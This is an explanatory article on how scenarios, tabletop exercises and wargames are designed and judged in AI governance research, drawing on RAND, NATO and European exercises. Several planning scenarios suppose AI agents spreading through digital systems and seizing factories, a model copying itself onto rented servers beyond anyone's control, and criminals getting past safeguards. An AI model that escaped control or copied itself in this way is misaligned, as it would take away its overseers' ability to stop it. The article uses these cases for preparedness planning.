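# Wargames and Scenario Exercises in AI Governance Research

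## What scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames are

AI governance is how governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the research concerns events that have not happened yet, such as thieves copying the trained parameters of a leading model, or a government learning that its rival is months away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. To study how people would act, researchers and officials write the situation down and put people in it. They call the result a scenario, a tabletop exercise, a simulation or a wargame, often interchangeably, although a story written by one person and a contest between six teams are very different kinds of evidence.

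### Definitions and two tests

A *scenario* is a description of a possible situation or course of events, written for people to discuss or play through. Soldiers use the word more narrowly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses it for the background story leading up to the crisis that opens play. Writers on AI often also include everything that happens after that, through to the ending.

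A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to a scenario, often with no opposing team. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes how a facilitator reads out an update on the situation, the players discuss what they might do, and the facilitator moves on to the next update. The players don't deploy any equipment. CISA's template for planners allows four hours, without time pressure.

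A *wargame* is an exercise in which players' decisions change what happens next, usually against other players with conflicting aims. None of the definitions below requires the scenario to involve fighting. The Ministry of Defence chose not to use NATO's formal definition, a simulation of a military operation under specific rules and data, because it left out the players' decisions. The ministry preferred one in which events "affect, and are affected by" what players decide, and Strategic Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on Wargames* (2024) repeats it almost word for word. NATO Allied Command Transformation's later *NATO Wargaming Handbook* uses a similar definition, in which people must make decisions and then respond to the consequences. A definition from political science, which Tecott quotes in a review, has four elements: human players, a scenario, rules, and outcomes that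 carry consequences.

The formats differ in whether players make decisions and whether those decisions change what happens next. A written scenario has no players. In a tabletop exercise, players make decisions, or at least say what they would decide, but the organizers usually deliver the prepared updates regardless. In a wargame, a decision in one round changes the situation that everyone faces in the next.

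Definitions differ on whether a wargame needs an opponent. The teaching slides *Wargaming for Security Analysis* reserve the word "wargame" for exercises with an adversary or competitor who pushes back, and the Ministry of Defence calls the adversarial element perhaps the key characteristic. NATO Allied Command Transformation requires only "friction", which can come from scarce resources, poor information or a hard negotiation. The looser definition suits AI governance better, because a regulator and a company may want much the same outcome and still disagree about who bears the cost.

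### The parts of an exercise

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early AI game that later grew into Intelligence Rising. One version has eight *roles*: a president and a defence chief each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Alphabet and Tencent. Each player pursues the role's aims within the limits the real person would face.

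Play runs in *turns*, rounds in which players receive information, decide what to do, and learn the result. In these games, each turn represents one or two years. Players negotiate, choose some actions in secret and others in public, and then hear a "world update" about what has changed.

*Adjudication* is deciding what follows from the players' moves, by fixed rules, expert judgment, or both. In the eight-player version, dice determine whether a research project succeeds, with one die for each unit of AI "talent" the player commits to it. In the earlier, looser games, the decision fell mostly to the *facilitator*, the person who runs the session and often adjudicates it. Avin and colleagues admit that results then depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. The Ministry of Defence likewise worries that umpires in general can become the "dominant player".

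An *inject* is new information that the organisers introduce during play, such as a leaked memo or news of a power failure. Injects keep a discussion moving and can take the place of a live opponent. Organisers can also use them, as well as the opening scenario, to steer the exercise.

When play stops, the *debrief* begins. The facilitator reveals whatever was secret, players compare the final state of the world with their roles' goals, and anyone who thinks the facilitator ruled wrongly can say so. The organisers then write the *after-action report*, their account of what was played, decided and learned. It is usually the only source for people who did not attend. CISA advises planners to appoint separate note-takers for the report so that the facilitator can focus on the discussion.

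The *scenario author* is the person or body that decides the starting facts, the actors, the injects and the information that players will lack. Most of this work happens before the exercise begins. CISA tells planners not to play in their own exercise, since they know its details in advance.

### Three borderline cases

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario, a detailed written forecast of the arrival of superhuman AI with two alternative endings. Readers can choose which ending to read, but the authors wrote both, and nobody plays a president or a lab director and does something the authors had not planned. A facilitator could turn it into a wargame by stopping the story at some month, assigning roles and discarding the rest of the story.

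A one-turn crisis discussion is harder to classify. Suppose a dozen former officials read two pages about an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, play a president's advisers, argue for ninety minutes and agree on a recommendation. This is a tabletop exercise, even if the facilitator announces the result before ending the session, because the players never have to respond to that result. The Ministry of Defence holds that game time must pass in a wargame so that players face the consequences of their choices. The smallest possible wargame therefore has two decisions with a consequence between them. A single turn can show what people choose first, but not whether they would stick to it once another government had responded.

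Some formats change category with small changes in how the facilitator runs them. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts the seminar game as a wargame, although it has no formal adjudication and players talk through their actions and the likely results. Their decisions shape events if the group carries on from the results it has agreed, but not if the facilitator goes back to a prepared script. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine of the US emergency management agency, raises a similar doubt because it allows a game's consequences to be "pre-scripted". Players can still affect events, within limits, if the script has several branches, but not if it has only one track.

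The third case is a company's incident drill. Staff at an AI developer might practise what to do when an alarm suggests that someone is copying a model. FEMA defines a drill as an exercise of a single function, with results measured against an established standard. The players hardly decide anything, because the plan already sets out the right action and the drill checks whether they take it. If the same staff sit down with a facilitator and discuss what they would do, they are holding a tabletop exercise. If a second team plays the intruder and may change its approach when the defenders respond, the exercise is a wargame.

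News reports tend to blur these distinctions. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which retells Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington could turn on them after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Such a rehearsal counts as a wargame only if someone plays Congress and the public and can respond to what the executives do.

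### What exercises are for

Organisers run exercises for at least five purposes, and each one favours a different design.

| Purpose | What the organisers want at the end | Design that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Findings about how people in these positions decide | The same opening for several groups, free choices, full records |
| Training | Players who have practised hard decisions | Room to fail, quick feedback, events chosen for the lesson |
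| Testing a plan | A list of the plan's weak points | The real plan, the people who would carry it out, a determined opponent |
| Persuading | An audience that takes a danger or a policy seriously | Senior players, vivid events, a clear outcome |
| Building relationships | People who know one another and will pick up the phone | Unhurried talk, mixed groups, no record of who said what |

In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to give a game one main objective, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. The Ministry of Defence still quotes him. NATO Allied Command Transformation makes the same distinction between "learning" and "analytic" wargames, but concedes that most games contain some of each.

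Building relationships and collecting research data can conflict when one session has to do both. CISA recommends tabletop exercises partly because they let organisations become acquainted, and it tells planners that a group need not get through every item for the exercise to succeed. That advice suits relationship-building, but it ruins a comparison between five groups if two of them never reach the decision the researcher cares about. Keeping records helps the research but can make participants less candid. NATO Allied Command Transformation says an analytic game needs at least one or two analysts for each team of players, and an official from a rival country who sees them typing may well say only what his ministry would approve of. Organisers of Track II dialogues, the unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, have to accept this trade-off.

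Training people and testing a plan also conflict, though both look like practice. Trainees learn by trying things that fail, but any test of a plan is an assessment. The Ministry of Defence warns that too much assessment, even unconscious assessment, stifles risk-taking, and NATO's handbook reports that some players refuse to make any decision for fear of being judged. Reusing a training scenario weakens research, because trainers choose events that bring out a lesson, and a researcher who later studies the players' choices may find only that lesson.

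Persuasion is the most awkward purpose because it can unintentionally corrupt the others. A British case shows a respectable form of it, in which the finding came out of the play and the advocacy came afterwards. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. One of the game's architects then made sure that Parliament heard about it. (The Ministry of Defence, which tells the story to promote wargaming, somewhat overstates the game's effects by including the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed in 1904.) An organiser who already knows what the audience should conclude will be tempted to write a scenario that allows no other outcome. Such an event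 may deeply impress the players without producing any evidence.

### From Kriegsspiel to AI

Modern wargaming began in Prussia, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops on a map and called them *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. In 1824 they showed the game to the chief of the general staff, who recommended it to the whole army. Avin and colleagues place the Prussian beginnings in the late eighteenth century; the date depends on which forerunner one counts. Designers still choose between its two styles of judging. In rigid Kriegsspiel, rules and mathematical tables settle each encounter, and in free Kriegsspiel an expert does.

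In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, extended the method from warfare to diplomacy. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) reports on five years of work there on a procedure for studying foreign affairs. The paper discusses modest benefits, and forecasting is not among them. The games taught their players something, let them test strategies before these were tried in real life, and identified problems for further research.

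Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, worked on crisis games at RAND in the late 1950s and with Lincoln Bloomfield at MIT. He made the best-known argument for playing out a crisis instead of thinking it through alone. However rigorous an analyst is, he cannot list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent in a game can do some of them. Hanfling's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* quotes Schelling conceding that games may not predict a Pearl Harbor, then challenging critics to show that games would have made people more inclined to ignore one.

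In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, wrote contrasting accounts of the future of oil and used them to challenge the assumptions of the company's managers. Unlike wargames, these scenarios didn't need players. Today's long written AI forecasts descend more from this tradition than from Kriegsspiel.

AI governance researchers began using games around 2018. By February 2020, Avin and colleagues had spent two years developing their game and had run more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. They wrote at the time that nobody had yet used role-play to study the future of AI. Such games have since become much more common, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* alone number in the hundreds.

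The field uses these exercises partly because it has few precedents to study. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames for rare events and for topics where evidence is hard to observe, and no government has yet had to respond to a rival's AGI. Many of the decisions also allow no trial run. For example, a state cannot seize an AI company for a month to find out how its allies react. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes this argument for simulation in general, mainly computer models, saying that regulators could try a rule on a model of society first and look for side effects.

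Games are also more useful when a technology may change a great deal within a few years and the outcome depends on how several organisations react to one another, because extrapolation then fails. When only small changes are likely, an analyst can extend the present trend, and a game adds little. A game of four to eight turns can cover between four and sixteen years. Fast change also makes scenarios go out of date. Avin and colleagues started their games at dates between 2020 and 2028, and most of that range has already passed.

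There is some evidence that people predict decisions in a conflict better by role-playing it than by only thinking about it. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions that parties to real conflicts had made. Both experts and novices did badly when they tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately. The experimenters could score those predictions because the conflicts had already ended. Nobody can yet score predictions about a crisis over AGI this way, so the experiments give a reason to try role-play on AI but don't show how accurate it would be there.

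## How a scenario is written

Players usually see a page or two of background and a problem. The scenario author's choices in writing those pages largely determine what anyone can learn from the session. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a typical scenario, Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times at RAND in 2025. It is a convenient example because they explain many of their choices, some of which had visible drawbacks.

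### The steps

The author starts with a research question. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what US officials would try to find out in an AI crisis, and what capabilities and ready-made plans they would wish they had. Some armies formalise this step. In the planning method of ABCA, a multinational army programme, analysts break the sponsor's issues into sub-issues and write a plan for collecting data. They then use that plan to draw up the list of scenario events, according to an outline on the Canadian site OpAnalytics. Authors who start with an exciting event instead tend to get an engaging session but notes that don't help answer a research question.

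The writer next chooses the decision that players must face. In Robot Insurgency, players sit on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers, and recommend a response to a huge cyberattack. A decision is worth playing if informed people would disagree about it and the players' roles give them the power to carry out their answer. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where one group nearly failed the second test. Groups proposed AI tools for detecting disease outbreaks, looked for ways to misuse them, and then planned their introduction as government managers. One promising proposal needed legal authorities that the agency in the scenario did not have, but policy experts in the room noticed and the group changed its plan.

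The author then decides what the AI can do and when the story takes place. RAND sets these exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics are as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change. If the author leaves this vague, players argue about whether an AI could do what the scenario describes. Batalis and colleagues found that detailed assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" debates. But RAND's rule can make a scenario inconsistent. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents spread through the world's digital systems and seize factories while everything else stays the same. A world with agents that capable would probably also have put them to work in banks, armies and network defence, so the players face AI from a later period in a world that otherwise resembles 2025.

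The choice of actors determines who can refuse a request during the exercise. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an exercise in which some players represented American agencies and others represented China. Robot Insurgency had only American officials. Its players said they would need the AI labs' experts and information from the owners of the affected networks, but nobody played a lab or a network owner, so the players could assume they would get that help without bargaining for it.

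The scenario then needs an event that forces the players to meet. In Robot Insurgency, an attack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure controls kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The Institute for Security and Technology used a less dramatic trigger, ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI lab might have lost control of a system. A dramatic trigger gets the discussion going, but the exercise then doesn't test whether officials would have noticed the problem in time. It also favours sudden disasters. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, built a library of AI crises for governments and preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. Such a library will have few scenarios about slow changes that never give a cabinet a reason to meet on any particular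 day, such as officials gradually handing their judgment over to AI systems.

Deciding what to hide from players is harder than it looks. In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, players don't know who is behind the attack. Those who suspected China considered moves to pre-empt it around Taiwan, while for those who suspected a rogue AI, the effective response was to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The attacker's identity changes the decision, which is a good reason to hide it, but hiding it also shapes the findings. Smith and colleagues list the need for rapid attribution among their main results, yet players will nearly always ask who was responsible if the author has withheld it. How much the players' responses differed is more informative.

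Leaving gaps in a scenario can also help. Batalis and colleagues left some details of their misuse session open, and groups lost time debating what to focus on, but those discussions also produced the workshop's most novel insights. One idea about misuse was to flood a disease-surveillance system with false alarms to distract from a real attack. An author who wants many ideas can leave such details open, but has to specify them if the aim is to compare groups.

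Injects then move the crisis along. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) recounts some from a 1995 RAND exercise. In the first, cash machines malfunctioned at Georgia's two largest bank chains. The next introduced a possible culprit, with CNN reporting that intelligence agencies suspected Iran of using computer experts against Western economies. Shortly afterwards CNN lost its satellite signal, which cut off a source of news.

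The usual mistake is to write too many injects. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) warns that too many can overwhelm players, and recommends tools that let facilitators change the timing and order in response to what players do. Two organisers of a cyber wargame wrote in The Cipher Brief that, with only 90 minutes, they limited each of their two scenarios to one adversary and five or six hostile actions. A less obvious mistake is to have every inject present a worse situation than the last, because players who chose to wait then always look foolish, even if waiting was a sound choice.

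The questions for the players are written last. "How should the government shut the model down?" is a bad question because it assumes that the government should. Vague questions lead to vague answers, and a facilitator needs follow-ups ready. Australia's National AI Centre, in *Test your scenario* (2026), tells facilitators who hear "we would check the policy" to ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The guide also withholds the scenario from participants until the day of the exercise, so nobody arrives with a prepared answer.

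### Three ways of choosing a scenario

A research question still leaves hundreds of possible crises to choose from. One method, close to the contrasting futures that Shell's planners wrote in the 1970s, is to take two important uncertainties and cross them. Suppose an author doesn't know whether the most capable AI will stay with a few companies or spread through models that anyone can download, nor whether Washington and Beijing will warn each other about accidents. Crossing these gives four futures:

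| | The two governments share warnings | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies hold the best AI** | Officials manage most incidents with a few phone calls | Each side suspects the other's labs after every accident |
| **Anyone can download it** | Governments warn each other but cannot recall the models | Criminals use the models freely and each capital blames the other |

A planner can then look for measures that help in all four boxes. The think tank CFG lists six actions for Europe that it considers urgent across different AI futures, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

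The method guarantees variety only along the axes the author picks. Mengesha and colleagues use three either/or axes, which give eight combinations for each class of threat. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit one combination, they keep the more severe. They wanted an explicit procedure because 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of emergency capabilities was skewed toward it. They admit that another team would choose other axes, but critics can see which ones they chose.

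*Assumption-based planning*, a method from US Army planning in the 1990s, starts from a plan. The scenario writer finds an assumption the plan depends on and writes a scenario in which that assumption is false. For example, a government might plan to deal with a dangerous model by ordering its developer to switch it off. This plan assumes that the developer controls every copy, so the writer could set the scenario a month after thieves copied the model.

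Alkire, Lingel and Hanser (2018), in *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations*, turned this into a tabletop exercise. They describe an operation in the past tense, as one that has already succeeded, and ask participants which assumptions must have held. Participants first judge how much damage each failure would have done, and only then how likely it was, because people seldom examine the consequences of something they have already dismissed as improbable. For each serious risk, participants look for *shaping actions*, which help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which they can take if it fails. In the example, better security at the developer is a shaping action, and having cloud companies cut off anyone running a stolen copy is a hedging action. The past tense may also make participants less inclined to "fight the scenario"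 by disputing its premise instead of dealing with it. But the method needs an existing plan, and governments don't yet have one for many AI questions.

The remaining method works backwards from a feared outcome. Suppose an AI agent is running on rented servers in four countries and nobody can stop it. The author asks what must have happened beforehand. Someone gave the agent a way to pay for servers, its developer missed a week of unusual activity, and no cloud company was required to check who its customer was. Any of these could become the opening scene. Hindsight can distort the scenario, because a chain of events built backwards from a disaster contains only the steps that led to it. The author therefore has to add the moments when a competent official could have broken the chain.

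### Plausible scenarios and probable ones

A scenario is *plausible* if an informed reader can follow it from the present to the situation it describes without finding a step that contradicts what is known. Its *probability* is the chance that its events will occur. Authors often confuse the two because added detail makes a story easier to believe, even though it also makes the story less likely to come true. If a scenario requires six events, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Adding a seventh event with the same chance may make the story more vivid, but it lowers the figure to about 8 per cent.

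Mengesha and colleagues point out that even the likeliest detailed scenario is unlikely, citing British planning for pandemics. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come, but planners had not anticipated a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. Choosing scenarios by probability also removes some that matter. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those below a likelihood of one in 100,000 years. Such rules would exclude much of what worries people about advanced AI because it is so novel.

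An unlikely scenario can still be useful if its lesson doesn't depend on the story coming true. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Thinking it through raises the questions of who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need. If no agency would be in charge, that gap already exists in government today, and it would matter just as much if a thief had copied the model. A good check is to change the incidental details and see whether the lesson still holds. If a recommendation holds only when the attack comes from one particular country, the scenario has to be probable as well as plausible.

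The risk is that players leave believing the story. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran the Iran exercise in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996) six times, revising it along the way. They deliberately packed the more extreme cyber threats they had come across into one short crisis. Participants almost always came to see the danger as more serious during play. Some of that was probably learning, since many had barely considered the subject before. But an afternoon spent on a vivid crisis can have the same effect on people who have learned nothing, and the exercise could not distinguish the two. Organisers could at least ask players to estimate the danger before and after play, and tell them plainly that the scenario was not chosen for being likely.

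### The "Day After" format

In RAND's "Day After" format, participants work through a prepared crisis and then work backwards from it. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used the format to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, with more than 200 participants across four series of exercises. Groups of 6 to 12 advised an imaginary president. In the first step, "the day of", they faced a critical change in the nuclear balance. In the second, "the day after", someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the third, "the day before", they went back months or years to consider what policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president.

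The researchers had considered a game between a team playing the United States and a team playing a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare groups' decisions, and because running the games would have distracted them from watching the players. The format they chose avoids these problems by giving every group the same second step. The drawback is that nothing a group decides in the first step can change the second, which makes a "Day After" session a tabletop exercise, even if people call it a game.

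The version RAND now uses for AGI is shorter. It involves 10 to 16 people and has two turns over two hours, and only some runs include the step backwards. At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first advice. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, which made the runs slightly less comparable, even though the format is meant to keep them comparable.

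### FlowGPT in three European capitals

A European programme shows how a scenario's second turn can be its most important part. RAND Europe developed the programme with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, one each with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet.

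In turn 1, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, which is awkward for the state because it has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The model and the state's support are fictional, but the premise that criminals can get past a developer's safeguards is sound. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

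The Cabinet's position in turn 1 is strong but embarrassing. One company controls the model, and the government can use public money and contracts as leverage to make it restrict access, block suspicious customers or hand over its safety tests. If the company complies, the criminals lose their tool. But to act, ministers must admit a failure of oversight and confront a firm they have promoted as a national asset.

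Turn 2 adds a rival model that is just as capable, has few safety constraints and is *open-weight*. Weights are the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). When a developer publishes them, people anywhere can download the model, change it and run it themselves. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) credits this freedom with fostering both innovation and fears of misuse. The Cabinet can still put pressure on FlowGPT, but the criminals will switch to the new model. It can't cut off that model by putting pressure on one supplier, because copies are already on other people's machines, and anyone running a copy can remove any safeguards it has. Acting against FlowGPT therefore does the same political damage as in turn 1, without the benefit. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) similarly argues that real companies' restraint lasts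 only until someone else builds the same thing.

The rival in turn 2 is closer to the leading closed models than real open-weight models have been. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and CEPS cites a gap of 3.3 per cent between the top models of each kind on a public leaderboard. Removing this gap also removes whatever months of preparation it would give a real government. As Shamir and colleagues describe it, the turn also presents the open model only as a threat. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack after the guardrails of Western commercial models had blocked its attempts. A Cabinet given this case as an inject might have hesitated before treating every open-weight model as a threat.

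Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the three sessions, although their list has seven entries:

- when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis instead of a routine problem
- how to deal with a national champion that the state has funded
- how to manage risk when only the developer can assess its model
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure, with proposals ranging from limiting access to the model to staging mock attacks
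- how to use the crisis to pay for lasting preparedness
- whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries

The author had written several of these issues into the scenario. Officials could hardly avoid discussing a champion that the scenario made them fund, or an open-weight model that it introduced in turn 2. All three Cabinets took up the same issues, perhaps because the issues matter in all three countries, or perhaps only because all three were given the same scenario.

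The crisis threshold is more informative, because officials got stuck on it. Without agreed triggers, they debated what they were facing instead of acting, and they concluded that governments should settle the triggers in advance. They also came to prefer specific, practical warnings to the organisations most at risk over general alarms or silence, though nothing in the basic premise dictated this. Their wish for independent testing follows more directly from the script, but it has outside support. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that the EU has legal authority over AI but no trusted body able to evaluate sensitive frontier models, while Britain has one. That British body helped develop the exercise, which is one reason to ask who writes scenarios.

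### Keeping a scenario current

According to CEPS, AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 per cent to 96 per cent in about two years. Officials would now learn the wrong lesson from a scenario written at the start of that period in which AI only helps criminals write better emails. Scenarios can also become outdated without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues say this happened with the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, which kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They propose agreeing in advance on signposts, which are developments that oblige the owners of a scenario library to revisit it.

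For that to work, authors have to write down their technical assumptions separately from the story. "AI has become very powerful" gives nobody anything to check. A useful entry contains a claim, dated evidence and the result that would show it to be out of date. For a scenario like FlowGPT, such a list might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence when written | Revise if | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
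| An open-weight rival can soon match the leading model | Gap of less than a year (*International AI Safety Report*, November 2025) | The gap grows to two years | Make the rival weaker, or delay turn 2 |
| Criminals can get past safeguards | About half of skilled attackers' efforts succeed within ten attempts (same source) | Success becomes rare | Have criminals steal the model instead |
| AI agents can do much of the work of a cyberattack | 96 per cent on Cybench (CEPS, June 2026) | Agents fail on harder, more realistic tests | Give human hackers a larger part |
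| Government depends on the developer's own tests | No trusted EU testing body (CEPA, 2026) | One gains access to leading models | Give players an independent assessment that the developer disputes |

Agents score 96 per cent on the benchmark in the third row, so it can hardly measure further progress, and the author needs a harder test before the next revision. The list should also mark premises that the author invented for the game, such as the state's funding of FlowGPT. These premises need a reason for being included but no evidence.

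*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) recommends treating scenarios as assets that gain value over time, and reports that rerunning one for a new group takes little more than adjusting the context and refining the content. In research, however, each change makes the new run harder to compare with the old ones. An author can keep the scenario fixed for a whole series of runs, revise it before the next series, and number the versions so that readers know which one each group played.

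## How roles, rules and judging shape a game

Two organisers can start from the same background material and run very different games. One might cast players as the American and Chinese presidents and let them talk for an afternoon. The other might add two technology companies, let everyone act in secret and roll dice to decide the results. An after-action report describes what happened, but readers often can't tell how much these design choices influenced the players.

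### Roles, secrecy and time

Adding more roles to a game does not always improve it. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, a role-play about a race to build advanced AI, the designers tried adding teams that neither did leading AI research nor governed the companies that did. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) recall that these teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This helps explain why the standard game has only two governments, the United States and China, and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Giving minor actors a full role can also mislead players. In *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), Dstl, the British defence laboratory, warns that games which treat all actors as equals inflate some roles and understate others. For example, a game that gives a small country as many moves per turn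 as China will exaggerate what small countries can do.

Each role also needs aims. One enthusiast's variant, *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, gives each group goals, resources and weaknesses. Intelligence Rising also defines victory. According to its slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if it leads everyone else by three points in military, diplomatic, cyber or financial power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures. The slides list no reward for jointly keeping the peace or agreeing to stop. A player who races under these rules may be reasoning as a president would, or may just be trying to win the game.

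Players also need to know enough about their roles to be convincing. Avin and colleagues handed out sheets on each organisation and character, but many players still had some idea only of what an American president can do, and not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their mostly American and European players were more comfortable in Western roles, though it wasn't clear that this made them accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Taking a role can also affect how a player judges facts. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with identical data made different forecasts depending on the role they were playing.

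A game's secrecy rules determine how easily players can cheat. In Intelligence Rising, each team chooses two policy actions per turn and must make at least one public. All teams commit before seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once and reports the results of secret ones privately. A government can therefore sign a treaty in public and secretly fund a forbidden project in the same turn. If every action were public, players would have to find subtler ways to cheat, and a game about verification would have little to test.

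A turn in Intelligence Rising takes about half an hour and represents two years. The players' government can take only two actions in that time, while a real one would take hundreds. The designers set this limit to make attention scarce. A team that learns of a new danger after committing its actions must wait until the next turn to respond. A crisis game whose turns each represented a few hours would allow many exchanges within a fictional month, but it would end long before the technology had changed.

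### One theft, judged three ways

If China's players secretly try to copy the weights of Alphabet's best model, someone has to decide whether they succeed. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that methods for deciding differ in how much the referees contribute and, separately, in how much chance can affect the result. Strict rules can work without dice, and an expert who rules freely may still roll them.

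*Rigid adjudication* settles the theft by a rule set before play began. The simplest such rule is that the team with more cyber power always wins. Intelligence Rising uses six-sided dice and counts a 5 or a 6 as a success. A hypothetical rule could give each side one die per point of cyber power and let each of the defender's successes cancel one of the attacker's. If China commits three points and Alphabet has two, the theft succeeds 43 per cent of the time, rising to 70 per cent if Alphabet has no defence. Anyone can check such a ruling, and another group that makes the same move gets the same odds.

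The weak point is the source of the numbers. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, notes that an army can take the odds of a rifle shot from a marksman's record, but he puts cyber operations among the "unmeasurable" cases, where data are missing or human nature matters more. The 43 per cent figure is correctly calculated from an invented rule. Dstl tries to make such rules more credible in its game Contested. Players choose from a long list of actions and fill in order forms, and the adjudicator looks up the chances and consequences in a booklet that experts have reviewed and players have tested. People can therefore argue about the numbers before the game, when there is time. But a player with an unusual plan, such as hiring away the engineer who guards the model, may have to settle for the nearest action on the list.

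Under *free adjudication*, an expert decides what happens, drawing on historical precedent, personal experience, reasoned debate and judgement (Wargame Developments, *Types of Wargame*). For example, China's players might tell the facilitator in private that they have bribed an engineer to steal an AI model from Alphabet. The facilitator asks how the engineer will get such a large file past the company's monitoring and finds the answer only half convincing. The facilitator therefore rules that China gets last year's model and that Alphabet notices the theft six months later. No table would have produced that result, and it gives both teams something interesting to deal with. A different facilitator, who believed that AI companies have poor security, might have given China the newest model. If the facilitator doesn't write down the reason for the ruling, nobody can tell afterwards whether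 a war two turns later resulted from the players' decisions or from the ruling.

In *matrix games*, players argue about what happens. *Free Engle Matrix Games* describes a common form in which a player states an action, its result and three reasons why it would happen. China's player might argue that the lab has hired too fast to vet everyone, that its contractors have broad access, and that Chinese intelligence has years of practice. Other players may argue for a different result, and a referee then sets the roll needed. In the shortest version of the rules, the player rolls two dice and succeeds on seven or more, a 58 per cent chance. A referee who found the counter-arguments strong might require nine or more, which cuts the chance to 28 per cent.

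A secret theft is awkward to handle in a matrix game. If China's player argues the case openly, Alphabet's players learn of the attempt and must pretend that they haven't. If the player argues it privately, nobody from Alphabet can object, and the method becomes free adjudication with a dice roll at the end. Under the shortest rules, an action that fails can never happen later in the game, whereas a real intelligence service would try again. Dstl often uses matrix games and considers them powerful for teaching and for mapping a problem. It criticises them as a tool for analysis because similar actions can get different rulings even within one game, and because the format favours people who argue confidently in front of a group. A confident general's mistaken argument about computer security may therefore get better odds than a shy engineer's correct one.

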